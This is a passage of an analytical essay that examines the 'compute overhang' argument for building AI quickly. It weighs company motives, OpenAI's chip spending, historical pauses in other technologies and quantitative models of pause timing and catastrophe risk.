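The same rule applies to agreement within a company. Altman wrote that "many of us" held the view, but his colleagues' agreement does not necessarily add evidence for it. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argues that once a listener has taken one expert's opinion into account, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. He calls someone who would agree equally often in both cases a "non-discriminating reflector." Such a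 person need not always agree with the leader. Someone who agrees 40 percent of the time still adds no evidence if the rate is 40 percent whether or not the claim is true.

Selective hiring can produce the same result even if nobody defers to anyone else. Imagine 100 qualified researchers, of whom 20 accept the overhang argument, and a company that hires only from those 20. Everyone inside would agree, even if each had reached the view independently. An outsider could learn only about the company's hiring from that agreement, and the informative figure would still be the 20 in 100 qualified researchers who accept the argument.

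A company that wants people to accept an argument has a strong reason to publish good evidence for it, so its failure to publish any can count against the argument. Suppose OpenAI would have published supporting measurements with probability 0.5 if the argument were true and 0.1 if it were false. The probability of publishing none is then 0.5 if the argument is true and 0.9 if it is false, so the absence of published measurements lowers the odds that it is true by almost half. These numbers are invented, and the two probabilities would be closer if the company keeps such data from competitors or never collected it. Still, this inference is sounder than doubting the argument merely because the company benefits from it, since it relies on the absence of evidence the company had reason to publish.

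### When motive should change our minds

Motive matters most when outsiders have only the company's word. Chip sales and hardware prices are public, so anyone can check how fast compute grows. The evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research, which bears directly on how sudden takeoff would be, is mostly in companies' internal records. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI said its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began tracking the figure in January 2025. OpenAI also said that more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours had still needed a person to step in at least once. Outsiders cannot check either figure, so they have to ask what OpenAI would have published had the numbers been different.

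Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of studies with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those that drug companies funded. If both groups tested equally good drugs, the nonprofit studies were always right, and company studies were never unfavourable for a good drug, then company studies would be unfavourable for only about one bad drug in eight. A company study that was not unfavourable would raise the chance that a drug is good only from 62 percent to about 65 percent, while an unfavourable one would establish that the drug is bad. These assumptions may exaggerate the companies' bias, since companies may have funded trials of more promising drugs, but they show why an admission against interest deserves more weight than a convenient finding.

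It is often hard to tell which of an AI company's admissions go against its interests. OpenAI published a figure showing that its agents still need help. This makes its technology look less advanced, but it also reassures anyone who worries that people are losing control of the research, so the company had reasons both to publish the figure and to withhold it.

Motive also matters when a conclusion depends on estimates that nobody can check. On the earlier estimate, a pause gains about six months now and loses three later. If an impartial person valued a late month at 1.5 early ones, the three lost months would be worth 4.5 early months, less than the six gained, and the pause would be worthwhile. Someone who would rather not pause might raise both estimates by a quarter, to 3.75 months lost and a value of 1.875 each. The loss would then be worth about 7 early months, and the pause would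 do net harm. Neither adjustment would look unreasonable on its own, and a person could make both without noticing any bias.

Here the company's endorsement is weak evidence for the conclusion, and its individual estimates need scrutiny too. A careful reader would ask for each estimate separately and for the range of values over which the conclusion holds. Altman gave no numbers, so readers have no estimates to correct for bias.

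Finally, a company may have picked its argument from a long list. Suppose that building AI quickly is dangerous and that ten arguments for its safety are all unsound. If each independently has a one in five chance of looking convincing to a careful reader, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. A company determined to go fast would usually find a convincing argument even in this case, so finding one is only weak evidence that going fast is safe.

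Vitalik Buterin's *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025) gives a general form of this worry. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, asks how easily people can use a style of argument to justify what they had already decided for other reasons. "If your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing," he writes. Arguments that accept harm now for a larger benefit later are vulnerable to this because the later benefit is so hard to check. Alexander reconstructed three such arguments that OpenAI might have had for going fast in 2023. Besides the compute argument, he supposed that the company might want to keep its lead so that it could slow down later, or might expect an early, limited AI disaster to frighten governments into acting in time.

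OpenAI did not invent the overhang argument, but a company can choose an existing argument for its convenience as easily as it can invent one. Critics have not shown that OpenAI chose this argument for that reason. Their case would be stronger if they could show that the company considered several safety arguments, including some that favoured slowing down, and publicised only the convenient ones. Without such evidence, the possibility that OpenAI chose the argument for convenience is a reason to test it more rigorously than if it came from someone with no stake in the conclusion.

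### Answering the argument itself

Defenders of the companies usually say that critics should answer the companies' arguments and leave their motives alone. Alexander made much the same point in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), published on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, four years before he compared OpenAI with ExxonMobil. He warns that anyone can name a bias on either side of almost any question, and that people readily see the biases that favour their opponents but overlook those that favour themselves. An interested party may also know more about the subject. Alexander would expect an immigrant to understand immigration policy better than the average citizen, despite having more to gain from it. By the same reasoning, the people who train the largest models may be biased and still be the best informed.

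Alexander allowed that it is fair to raise a bias if it will surprise the listener, if someone has measured it, or if a less biased source is available. The charge against OpenAI does poorly on the first two. Nobody is surprised to learn that an AI company profits from AI, and the critics have no measurements comparable to the figures on drug trials. Less biased sources do exist, particularly for chip production and prices, but they are harder to find on the wider question of whether speed is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares had no corporate incentive to warn against building superintelligence, as they point out, but they have staked their reputations on the danger for many years.

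Yudkowsky and Soares also defend judging claims on their merits when doing so helps their own side. Some people dismiss warnings of AI catastrophe as marketing, because frightening claims make a product sound powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that "if discussing danger is profitable, that doesn’t affect whether the danger is real." They are right, and by the same reasoning, an overhang can be real even if it is profitable to believe in it.

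Yet examining the argument on its merits may not settle it. Grace thought the considerations for speed could go either way, and a company that has to decide in the meantime will rely on its own estimates of risks that fall on everyone. A critic can then object to OpenAI making that judgement without claiming that the judgement is wrong, much as a court would remove a judge who owned shares in the defendant without first deciding the case.

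Some insiders accept that financial incentives could distort their own judgment. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. He still recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives." A commenter asked why he would take equity at all, when his own evaluation might one day suggest that further training was unsafe.

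## Whether buying more chips contradicts the argument

If an argument only supports what a company already wants to do, outsiders can't tell whether its leaders believe it. They learn more when following the argument would mean giving up something the company wants. Under the overhang argument, a growing stock of unused chips is a danger, but an AI company wants as many chips as it can get. Altman faced this conflict a year after he named a smaller compute overhang as a benefit of moving early.

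### The chip plan of 2024

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. The next day, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) argued in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that the plan contradicted Altman's own safety argument.

On Lovely's reading, that argument relies on scarce compute to slow takeoff. If training the first human-level system takes nearly all the compute anyone can assemble, its developers cannot make it much larger until they get more chips.

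Building more chips removes that brake. It brings human-level AI closer and shortens the time from there to superintelligence, so people have less time for safety work both before and after human-level AI arrives. Lovely added that research on AI at least tends to teach people something about how it works, whereas cheaper compute speeds things up "without any necessary increase in understanding."

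Lovely did not expect Altman to raise $7 trillion, but calculated that even one percent of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. Lovely also noted that Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had reviewed drafts of OpenAI's 2023 statement as board members, later voted to fire Altman. Lovely guessed that the chip plans had added to the tension, without claiming that they caused the vote. Lovely ended the article by inviting Altman to get in touch if he had changed his mind about compute overhangs.

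Altman does not appear to have answered, although he has often discussed compute since. In October 2025 he wrote on X that OpenAI had committed to about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, at a total cost of about $1.4 trillion over the years. He was comfortable with this because he expected revenue and the models' capabilities to grow. He also hoped to build an "AI factory" that could add a gigawatt every week at a much lower cost, once OpenAI had more confidence in its future models, its revenue and its technological and financial options. None of these considerations is about overhang. Lovely later commented on the LessWrong copy of the article that it had, unfortunately, aged well.

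### OpenAI's commitments and the world's chips

OpenAI has since given investors other figures. Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, reported in February that the company planned to spend about $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported that a company presentation from July listed about $856 billion for compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. The July figure is 43 percent higher, but Stan warns that the two may not cover the same things. The $1.4 trillion figure had no stated end date, so the lower figure in February does not necessarily mean that OpenAI cut its plans. Even the smallest of these totals is about 17 times the revenue of roughly $36 billion that OpenAI expected in 2026.

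OpenAI's purchases are part of a worldwide expansion. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total stock, which includes chips from earlier years, grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown faster, at around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025.

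These numbers show that OpenAI did not let concern about overhang limit its buying. They don't yet show a contradiction, because an overhang is compute that nobody uses for the most capable AI. A company that uses every new chip immediately could say it leaves nothing unused. Chips are in demand, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

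But chips already in use can still be part of an overhang. A chip used to answer customers' questions today can be used next month to train a new model, or to run copies of one, if its owner decides that use is worth more. Stein-Perlman measures overhang by how far developers could quickly enlarge their training runs, so a chip counts whenever its owner can reassign it.

By that measure, the recent record is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Its *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. The periods differ, but if both rates held at the same time, the largest training runs would use a growing share of the stock and the overhang would shrink.

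The fastest expansion in the industry's history had not used up the overhang. When Epoch AI compiled its estimate of training compute, the largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, had taken about 5×10²⁶ operations. The largest known data centre had the computing power of roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If the data centre achieved 40 percent of that rate, it could have repeated the Grok 4 run in about three weeks, or completed one almost five times as large in 100 days. Developers don't always disclose their largest runs, so the true gap may have been smaller.

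### Whether extra chips slow takeoff or speed it up

Commenters on the LessWrong copy of Lovely's article disputed whether more chips would make takeoff faster. Logan Zoellner objected that Lovely had misunderstood the terms. He wrote that a slow takeoff starts earlier than a fast one and builds gradually, which gives people more time with AI that is powerful but not yet dangerous.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that starting takeoff earlier would make it longer if its end date were fixed, but that people can move the end date too. Extra chips might make the end come earlier without affecting the start, or move the end by more than the start. In either case, takeoff would be faster.

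Zoellner denied that he had a fixed end date in mind. He distinguished three causes of faster AI progress: cheaper hardware, higher spending and better methods. He considered cheaper hardware more or less inevitable, so he argued that if governments banned large training runs while hardware kept improving, developers would rush to catch up when the ban ended. Byrnes answered that this was an argument about pauses, which neither Lovely nor anyone else in the discussion had brought up. He wanted to know what effect Altman's chip factories would have.

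Zoellner said more chips would make a slow takeoff more likely. He drew on Christiano's view that AI slightly below human level will already have a large economic effect, and that investment will run into the trillions before human-level AI exists. On this view, human-level AI will arrive in a world where people already use systems almost as good, and it will find fewer easy opportunities to gain power. Zoellner suggested that a shortage of advanced chip factories is also a kind of overhang, so advancing every technology makes people safer.

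Byrnes used two thought experiments to show that hastening AI does not always slow takeoff and that delaying it does not always speed takeoff up. In the first, all the scientific and economic progress of the next century happens overnight, so extremely powerful AI exists tomorrow, after a takeoff lasting one day. In the second, everyone on Earth hibernates for 20 years and then carries on where they left off, so takeoff is exactly as fast as it would have been without the delay.

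The effect depends on the bottleneck, whatever is holding back progress from today's AI to dangerous AI. Someone who wants a slow takeoff should be happy to speed up everything except the bottleneck. Byrnes thought that most people who expect AGI to come from methods like today's, including "the slightly-younger Sam Altman", see the limited supply of chips as all or much of the bottleneck. If they want a slow takeoff, making chips plentiful is what they should most avoid. Zoellner then conceded that he might have got carried away with seeing overhangs everywhere. He still thought that the $7 trillion was largely aspirational, and that any part of it that happened would have happened anyway.

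A small example shows where the two views differ. Suppose the compute behind the most capable AI is 1 unit today and grows tenfold every two years, close to how fast the world's stock of AI compute has grown since 2022. Suppose also that takeoff starts at 100 units and ends at 10,000. New chip factories could change the start and end dates in several ways.

| What the factories do | Start | End | Length |
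|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because nobody builds them | Year 4 | Year 8 | 4 years |
| Double the pace from today | Year 2 | Year 4 | 2 years |
| Double the pace from today, but the last step also needs a discovery that comes in year 8 | Year 2 | Year 8 | 6 years |
| Double the pace from year 4, when they open | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 years |
| Multiply compute by ten at once, with normal growth afterwards | Year 2 | Year 6 | 4 years |

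Extra chips lengthen takeoff only when the missing discovery fixes the end date. Smooth progress alone does not produce Zoellner's result. If the factories double the pace of compute growth starting today, compute grows smoothly throughout, but takeoff still takes half as long. For a plan like Altman's, the most realistic case may be that the factories open late, because chip factories take years to build. In that case, takeoff ends earlier but does not start earlier.

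The example also shows why Altman's position is harder to defend than Zoellner's. Someone who expects the end of takeoff to depend on a missing discovery can welcome more chips. But Altman argued in 2023 that a smaller compute overhang makes takeoff slower, which is true only if the supply of compute limits how fast takeoff goes. If it does, a larger supply makes takeoff faster.

Another commenter, who worked on AI accelerators (chips designed for AI), offered what is probably Altman's best defence. The commenter argued that the danger comes from powerful chips being available before anyone knows how to use them. If investors ignored AI for 20 years while the cost of compute halved every two to three years, compute would become 256 times cheaper and $7 trillion worth of it would cost about $27 billion. Somebody would eventually train a dangerous system on what had become a modest budget.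 Chips that go directly into AI data centres are different, in this view, because developers see the effects of each expansion and may notice problems before the hardware can support superintelligence. The commenter added that accelerators are designed for particular kinds of model, so the chips might be unable to run a radically different and more dangerous one.

Byrnes thought this defence made the wrong comparison. Altman's critics were asking whether OpenAI with a giant chip project is safer than OpenAI without one, not whether OpenAI should exist. The new factories would also make whatever sold best, which might include more flexible chips, and by competing for the AI market they would push older factories towards making such chips too. The defence explains how Altman could have believed in the overhang and still wanted more chips, but it doesn't show that the chips would slow takeoff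 down.

One commenter tried to quantify the plan and agreed that it would speed up takeoff. The commenter estimated that chip production would add computing power worth about 3 million human workers a year without the $7 trillion investment and 572 million with it, which the commenter called "kind of a fast takeoff actually." The larger number is wrong because the commenter assumed that each artificial worker needs 20 chips but then counted every chip as a worker. The corrected figure is about 29 million. Most of the remaining gap comes from pricing chips at $25,000 without the investment and $6,000 with it. At equal prices, the investment would slightly more than double the yearly addition, which is significant but far from explosive.

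### Progress that creates its own hardware

Both sides of this dispute assume that Altman could choose whether to enlarge the supply of chips. A deeper objection is that AI progress itself enlarges it. Each impressive model attracts customers and investors, whose money pays for more chips, data centres and power plants. A company that races ahead to use up the existing chips would therefore help to increase the supply.

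The timing of the boom supports this. The computing power of new chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI notes that the surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A good deal of the demand also comes directly from companies that build frontier models. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Nobody would have financed spending on that scale for a company whose models had stopped improving in 2023.

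Some LessWrong writers think this makes the overhang argument almost impossible to defend. One pointed to efforts to build and restart nuclear power plants for nearby data centres, which suggest that the effect reaches well beyond the chip industry. Another thought the argument had already lost its force. In this writer's view, a large overhang exists whatever anyone does now, because current learning methods are so inefficient and developers will be able to run so many copies of any model they produce.

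Defenders can answer that some hardware growth would happen without progress in AI. Chips became cheaper for decades before ChatGPT because people wanted better phones, games and scientific computers. Better chips also account for much of the recent growth in AI hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown about 2.5-fold a year while the number of chips in them has grown 1.6-fold, according to a summary in the newsletter Superintelligence, *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*. Improvements in the chips account for the other factor of about 1.6.

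The objection therefore depends on how much of the growth in the stock of chips is independent of AI progress. Suppose that racing leads to human-level AI in four years and restraint leads to it in eight, and that the first such system needs the same amount of compute in both cases. If the stock doubles every nine months during a race, it will be about 40 times its present size when the system arrives. For restraint to leave a larger stock, the number of chips would have to double more often than every 18 months for eight years.

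The general rule, if growth is counted in doublings, is:

independent share of growth > years until human-level AI with racing ÷ years until human-level AI with restraint

The rule is hardest to satisfy when the argument is used against short delays. If restraint postponed human-level AI by one year, from year 4 to year 5, waiting would leave a larger stock of chips only if more than 80 percent of hardware growth were independent of AI progress.

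The real share is uncertain but probably well below that. Belrose's estimate that computing power per dollar doubles every 30 months corresponds to 30 percent of the pace of the race. At that share, restraint would leave more chips only if it delayed human-level AI by more than nine years. Better chips give a 1.6-fold yearly gain, which corresponds to about half the pace, but half is likely too high because AI companies' money pays for much of the research behind those improvements.

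The assumption that chip purchases would collapse as soon as AI progress slowed may be unfair. Suppose instead that buyers kept spending as much each year as they do now, prices fell at Belrose's rate, and no chip ever wore out. If the stock has been growing 2.5-fold a year, the last year's purchases make up 60 percent of it, so constant spending adds a lot at first. After eight years the stock would be only about 21 times its present size, roughly half of what the race produced in four years. It would pass the race's four-year total shortly after year 10.

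The objection is strong against anyone who wants to race to avoid a delay of a few years, but much weaker against anyone worried about a delay of a decade or more. It also doesn't refute the whole case against pausing, because some unused compute would still build up during a pause if factories kept delivering chips.

Long construction times make this worse for a company that races first and pauses later. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to secure up to roughly 8 gigawatts of capacity in Ohio, with the first 800 megawatts due to come online by 2028. If developers halted training in 2027, sites they had ordered during the race could open during the halt.

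### What Altman may have believed

The chip plan is weak evidence that Altman was insincere. The plan is easy to understand if he never believed the overhang argument, and Yudkowsky and Soares regard the episode as a sign of opportunism. But he could just as easily have pursued the plan if he believed the argument and failed to connect it with chips, or if he had stopped believing it by then. The reports about the plan also came a year after his statement, so they show little about what he believed when he made the statement.

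Altman may well have changed his mind. Between the statement and the chip plan, demand for AI chips outran supply so badly that Elon Musk called them "considerably harder to get than drugs." Someone who saw that shortage from inside an AI company might reasonably have stopped worrying about idle hardware. OpenAI's 2025 safety statement also doesn't mention compute overhang. But the overhang was one of Altman's two reasons for thinking short timelines make a safe outcome more likely. If he gave up that reason, his case for short timelines became weaker, and one would expect him to say so or offer another reason.

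The record best fits the explanation that Altman believed the overhang argument but had not examined it. He gave no estimate of the overhang in 2023, and he did not mention it when he explained OpenAI's compute commitments in 2025.

This explanation is more charitable to Altman than the charge of lying, but it doesn't make his endorsement more useful to others. He used the argument when it favoured building AI soon, and there is no public sign that he considered it when it would have favoured buying fewer chips. He may have had an answer like the accelerator engineer's, that chips which are put to use immediately are not the dangerous kind, and Lovely's invitation gave him an easy chance to say so.

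## What evidence would count against the argument

Altman never explained what would change his mind about overhang, but the argument rests on several claims that evidence could contradict. How much evidence is needed to refute it depends on whether someone holds the strong version, that a pause does harm, or the weak version, that a pause helps less than it seems to. A LessWrong writer who examined these arguments in August 2023 complained that people often don't make clear which version they mean.

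The claim that a pause helps less than it seems is hard to refute, since almost any speed-up afterwards would confirm it. The claim that a pause does harm is easier to test, because it requires a side effect of the pause to outweigh the extra time gained. The LessWrong writer thought people should doubt such claims until they have looked at the details. If dangerous AI were two years away and a five-year pause began today, the pause would delay it by at least three years, however many chips piled up.

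The safety case for building AI sooner depends on the claim that delay is harmful. That claim rests on four premises from Hadshar and Lintz's analysis: compute keeps growing during a delay, capabilities jump faster when the delay ends, a sudden jump is more dangerous than gradual progress, and time with capable systems is worth more than time before them.

### Whether compute keeps growing

The premise about compute would be false if chipmakers cut production and developers cancelled data centres soon after a halt began. Today's chip sales don't show whether it is true, because no general halt is in force and AI progress drives much of the growth in sales.

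Commenters on the LessWrong post doubted that a pause would reduce demand for chips and research as much as its author expected. One thought existing commitments would keep hardware research going for a few years, and people would still enter the field unless the pause had lasted perhaps five years and everyone expected it to continue. Another pointed out that companies would still need chips to run the models they already had.

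The answer also depends on what the pause forbids. A cap on the largest training runs would allow most research and nearly all chip sales to continue, and one commenter estimated that 90 percent of the overhang problem would remain. A halt to all AI research and chip development would leave a much smaller overhang. Evidence from one kind of pause may therefore be of little use in judging another.

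Both sides can claim the chip shortage of 2023 as evidence. The LessWrong writer saw it as strong evidence against a sharp jump after a pause, because manufacturers who were cautious in a boom would be even more cautious once their largest customers stopped buying. A commenter replied that factories take time to build and that Nvidia, as a near-monopolist, had reason to limit supply, so a pause would let supply catch up. Distinguishing between these explanations would require seeing what chipmakers do when demand from AI developers falls.

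### The search for past overhangs

Even if compute accumulates during a pause, developers may not be able to use it quickly. Suppose that getting from today's AI to dangerous AI would take two years without a pause. If developers also needed two years after a pause to put all the accumulated chips to use, nobody would lose any time with advanced models. The pause reduces that time only if developers reach dangerous AI in less than two years after it ends, and the LessWrong writer thought the loss would be serious only if they put all the accumulated chips to use within months, or a year at most.

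No one has observed the end of a worldwide AI pause, so Jeffrey Heninger looked for similar cases in other technologies. The AI Impacts study drew on the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, mostly on production costs and quantities, and on 21 case studies of technological progress. In all, Heninger searched several hundred graphs for a clear upward trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. A case counted as an overhang only if the pause had an outside cause, such as a war or a ban, and the rapid growth came from better inputs that had accumulated during the pause. Heninger also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

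The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Someone set a new record in 1947, but significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. After the 1963 record, speeds rose very fast for two years and then stalled again, without quite returning to the trend of the 1920s and 1930s. Few people spent much money on record-breaking cars, so in a more important field, people might have adopted a similar advance sooner and more smoothly.

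Other cases looked similar but had different causes. Optical cable capacity stalled and then caught up with its trend because the next design needed three simultaneous changes, while most earlier advances had needed one. Particle accelerators slowed as each design reached its limits and sped up when physicists found a better one. Neither case involved an outside interruption. Prohibition did interrupt alcohol production in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, while industry in general kept improving. Heninger found no usable data on costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

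In the comments, a reader proposed the American navy between the world wars as an example of an overhang. Treaties had restricted battleship building, and the navy's tonnage then grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. Heninger checked the figures and found an apparent overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but for no other great power. After consulting a naval writer, Heninger stopped trusting the data, which mixed warships with support vessels and seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. The naval writer also noted that the United States would have built a great many ships in any war with Japan, so the war explains the growth at least as well as the earlier restrictions do.

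Heninger found no examples of overhang in other technologies and concluded that, after a pause, AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than a faster one, though overhang remains plausible enough to consider. One suggested reason is that bans rarely end completely. Scientists suspended experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974 and replaced the ban with strict guidelines a year later, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the ban. A ban can also drive away investors and talented people, who may be slow to return.

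Heninger also pointed to nuclear power. In the 1960s, reactors were quickly becoming cheaper to build, until tighter regulation reversed the trend. If the lost progress had accumulated in full, lifting the regulations today should make reactors about a million times cheaper, but even advocates of nuclear power hope for only a factor of ten.

The study is good evidence that complete catch-up is uncommon, but weaker evidence that a pause would be harmless. The hundreds of graphs without a pause are not evidence about what happens after one. Heninger does not report how many technologies resumed after an outside interruption, which is the number that would help. The overhang argument also does not depend on a full return to the old trend. Rapid progress after a pause could catch people unprepared even if AI remained less capable than it would have been without the pause. The land speed record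 is a partial example of this kind of progress.

A further objection is that AI differs from other technologies because compute keeps getting cheaper. AI developers can use extra chips to run methods they already have, whereas a better engine helps only someone who can design a car around it. One commenter added that when hardware improved in the past, AI researchers often beat existing records quickly by trying methods that older machines could not run. This shows that hardware can improve faster than researchers make use of it. But AI developers are much more important to chipmakers than racing drivers were to makers of jet engines, so chips may not keep improving at the same rate while developers are idle.

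If faster progress now means slower progress later, which Christiano called "a really strong bet," an unusually large advance should be followed by a slower period. Unpublished work at AI Impacts also tested this idea, and a researcher there reported that large advances in AI and other technologies seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress. The researcher called the work very preliminary, with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics, but it is one of the few attempts to test the claim.

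### How much more late time must be worth

Christiano thought it plausible that making AI a year more advanced would bring forward the arrival of AI capable of catastrophe by only half a year. He reasoned that chip production, investment, training and product development all take time, and that better AI speeds them up, but by less than a year.

This gives the same threshold as the estimate that a pause gains six months now and loses three later: speed improves safety only if late time is worth more than twice as much as early time. More generally, suppose that a one-year advance brings the end forward by s years, and that a late year is worth v early years. The world loses one early year and gains 1 − s late years, so the trade pays only if:

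v × (1 − s) > 1, or v > 1 ÷ (1 − s)

| End comes forward by | Late time gained | A late year must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 months | 1.3 early years |
| 6 months | 6 months | 2 early years |
| 9 months | 3 months | 4 early years |
| 11 months | 1 month | 12 early years |
| 12 months | None | No value is high enough |

The further the end comes forward, the more a late year must be worth relative to an early one to justify speed, and this threshold rises slowly at first and then very steeply. Someone who thinks a late year is worth three early ones should favour speed if the end comes forward by six months and oppose it if the end comes forward by nine. Christiano suspected that most safety work in 2023 was worth less than a tenth as much as work done close to catastrophe, though he thought the difference in average value was smaller. A ratio of ten would justify speed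 unless the end came forward by more than about 11 months.

Nobody can directly observe how far an advance moves the end date, because we don't know what would have happened without it, but forecasts offer indirect evidence. When a model is a year ahead of expectations, forecasters can record how much earlier they now expect human-level AI. If they usually move their estimates by about a year, s is close to 1 and the case for speed fails. If the advance attracts enough new investment, s could exceed 1, which would reduce late time as well as early time.

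The value of late time relative to the present also falls as AI improves, because the present gets closer to the end. A month in 2015, when researchers had only weak systems to study, may have been worth a tenth of a month near the end. A month in 2026 cannot be worth so little if the end is near. If Altman is right that takeoff has already begun, v may already be close to 1, and any advance that brings the end forward at all would then lose more than it gains. The overhang argument could therefore have been correct in 2015 and wrong by 2026, even if the way chips accumulate had not changed.

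### When a faster climb is more dangerous

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests the premise that a sudden jump is more dangerous than a gradual climb. Gan calls the risk from having a model in the world state hazard, and the risk from moving to a stronger one step hazard. Safety research lowers both:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × speed) × e^(−safety knowledge)

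If the cumulative hazard over the whole climb is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The 75 percent chance of catastrophe in Gan's 18-month scenario corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, half from state hazard and half from step hazard. Because progress accelerates, the second half of the climb takes only about three months, and three quarters of the danger falls in those months.

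Suppose a developer pauses for 12 months at the start and safety research achieves nothing. If compute did not grow, the pause would just add a year of exposure to the current model. But in the scenario, compute doubles every six months and research speed grows with its square root, so the developer resumes at twice the original speed. At the end of the climb, its speed is still about 35 percent higher than it would have been without the pause. The climb takes 11.2 months instead of 18, so the 12-month pause delays its end by only 5.2 months.

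This is an overhang in exactly the sense that advocates of speed fear, yet in the model it reduces risk:

change in cumulative hazard = exposure while waiting − exposure avoided by climbing faster = 0.028 − 0.201 = −0.173

The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 70 because waiting with the first model, which is fairly safe, adds little risk, while the faster climb shortens the time spent with the most dangerous models. A later pause means waiting with a more dangerous model, so pauses that begin after month 12.8 bring no benefit.

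That date depends on assuming that the pause lasts 12 months, safety research produces nothing, chips keep improving during the pause, and the danger ends once the climb is over. If the full-speed climb takes 36 months, the crossover moves to month 30. If state hazard were the same at every level of capability, a pause without learning would always add risk. The inputs come mostly from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says clearly that they are not estimates.

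The result also depends on step hazard being proportional to speed. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) explains that this holds if each risky experiment carries its own chance of catastrophe, however many others are under way. Doing the experiments sooner then leaves the total risk unchanged. Proportionality would fail if safety teams could not keep up with faster experiments, or if several new systems interacted in ways that nobody had time to study.

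Suppose that in Gan's scenario, doubling the speed quadruples the monthly danger of moving, while the total danger at full speed stays the same. The faster climb then adds about 0.29 of step hazard, and the early pause raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to nearly 78 percent, instead of lowering it to 70 percent. The pause becomes harmful when doubling the speed roughly triples the monthly danger.

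So the overhang argument can hold in Gan's model, but only if danger depends on speed in a way its advocates have not measured and safety research accomplishes almost nothing during the pause. If the developer moved its idle research chips to safety work, about a twentieth of the productivity Gan assumes would be enough to cancel the added risk from faster climbing. At the full assumed productivity, and with danger proportional to speed, a 12-month pause beginning at month 1.5 cuts the chance of catastrophe to 20 percent. Nobody knows how productive safety research would actually be.

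Gan's model also bears on the premise about late time. Time with advanced models adds exposure to danger, so it is valuable only if people learn enough from it to outweigh that exposure. Gan compares 12-month pauses that begin at different dates, after which the developer repeats the original climb at its original pace. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the climb, pausing at the start is still best, because knowledge gained early reduces the risk from then on. If half of that knowledge also becomes obsolete along the way, the best time to start the pause is month 9.2. Pausing then lowers the risk by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for pausing at the start.

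Higher late productivity can therefore be a reason to pause later rather than not at all. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion under many sets of assumptions, favouring quick development of AGI followed by a brief pause before full deployment. His case for speed rests largely on saving people who would otherwise die of ageing and disease, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

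Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a broader safety case for speed that does not depend on overhang. If the world is passing through a dangerous period, faster technological progress can end that period sooner. But their simplest result applies only when every technology that affects the risk speeds up equally, including the protective ones. They give an example in which accelerating one technology while safety measures improve at their old pace makes catastrophe certain. An AI company that speeds up the development of its own models is closer to that example than to an equal speedup.

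### Thresholds and freed hardware

According to the overhang argument, if developers keep all the world's AI chips busy, progress should be gradual, because no single discovery can suddenly release thousands of powerful AIs. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give two technical reasons to doubt this.

Their first reason is that intelligence may have thresholds beyond which a small improvement has large effects. The step from chimpanzee-level to human intelligence was gradual across generations, but too fast by evolutionary standards for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI that needs a large share of the world's compute might be just clever enough to invent much better algorithms and chips. A thousand AIs that are smarter than people and think thousands of times faster could soon follow. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a modern data centre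 uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much power as a large light bulb, so there is a lot of room to improve efficiency.

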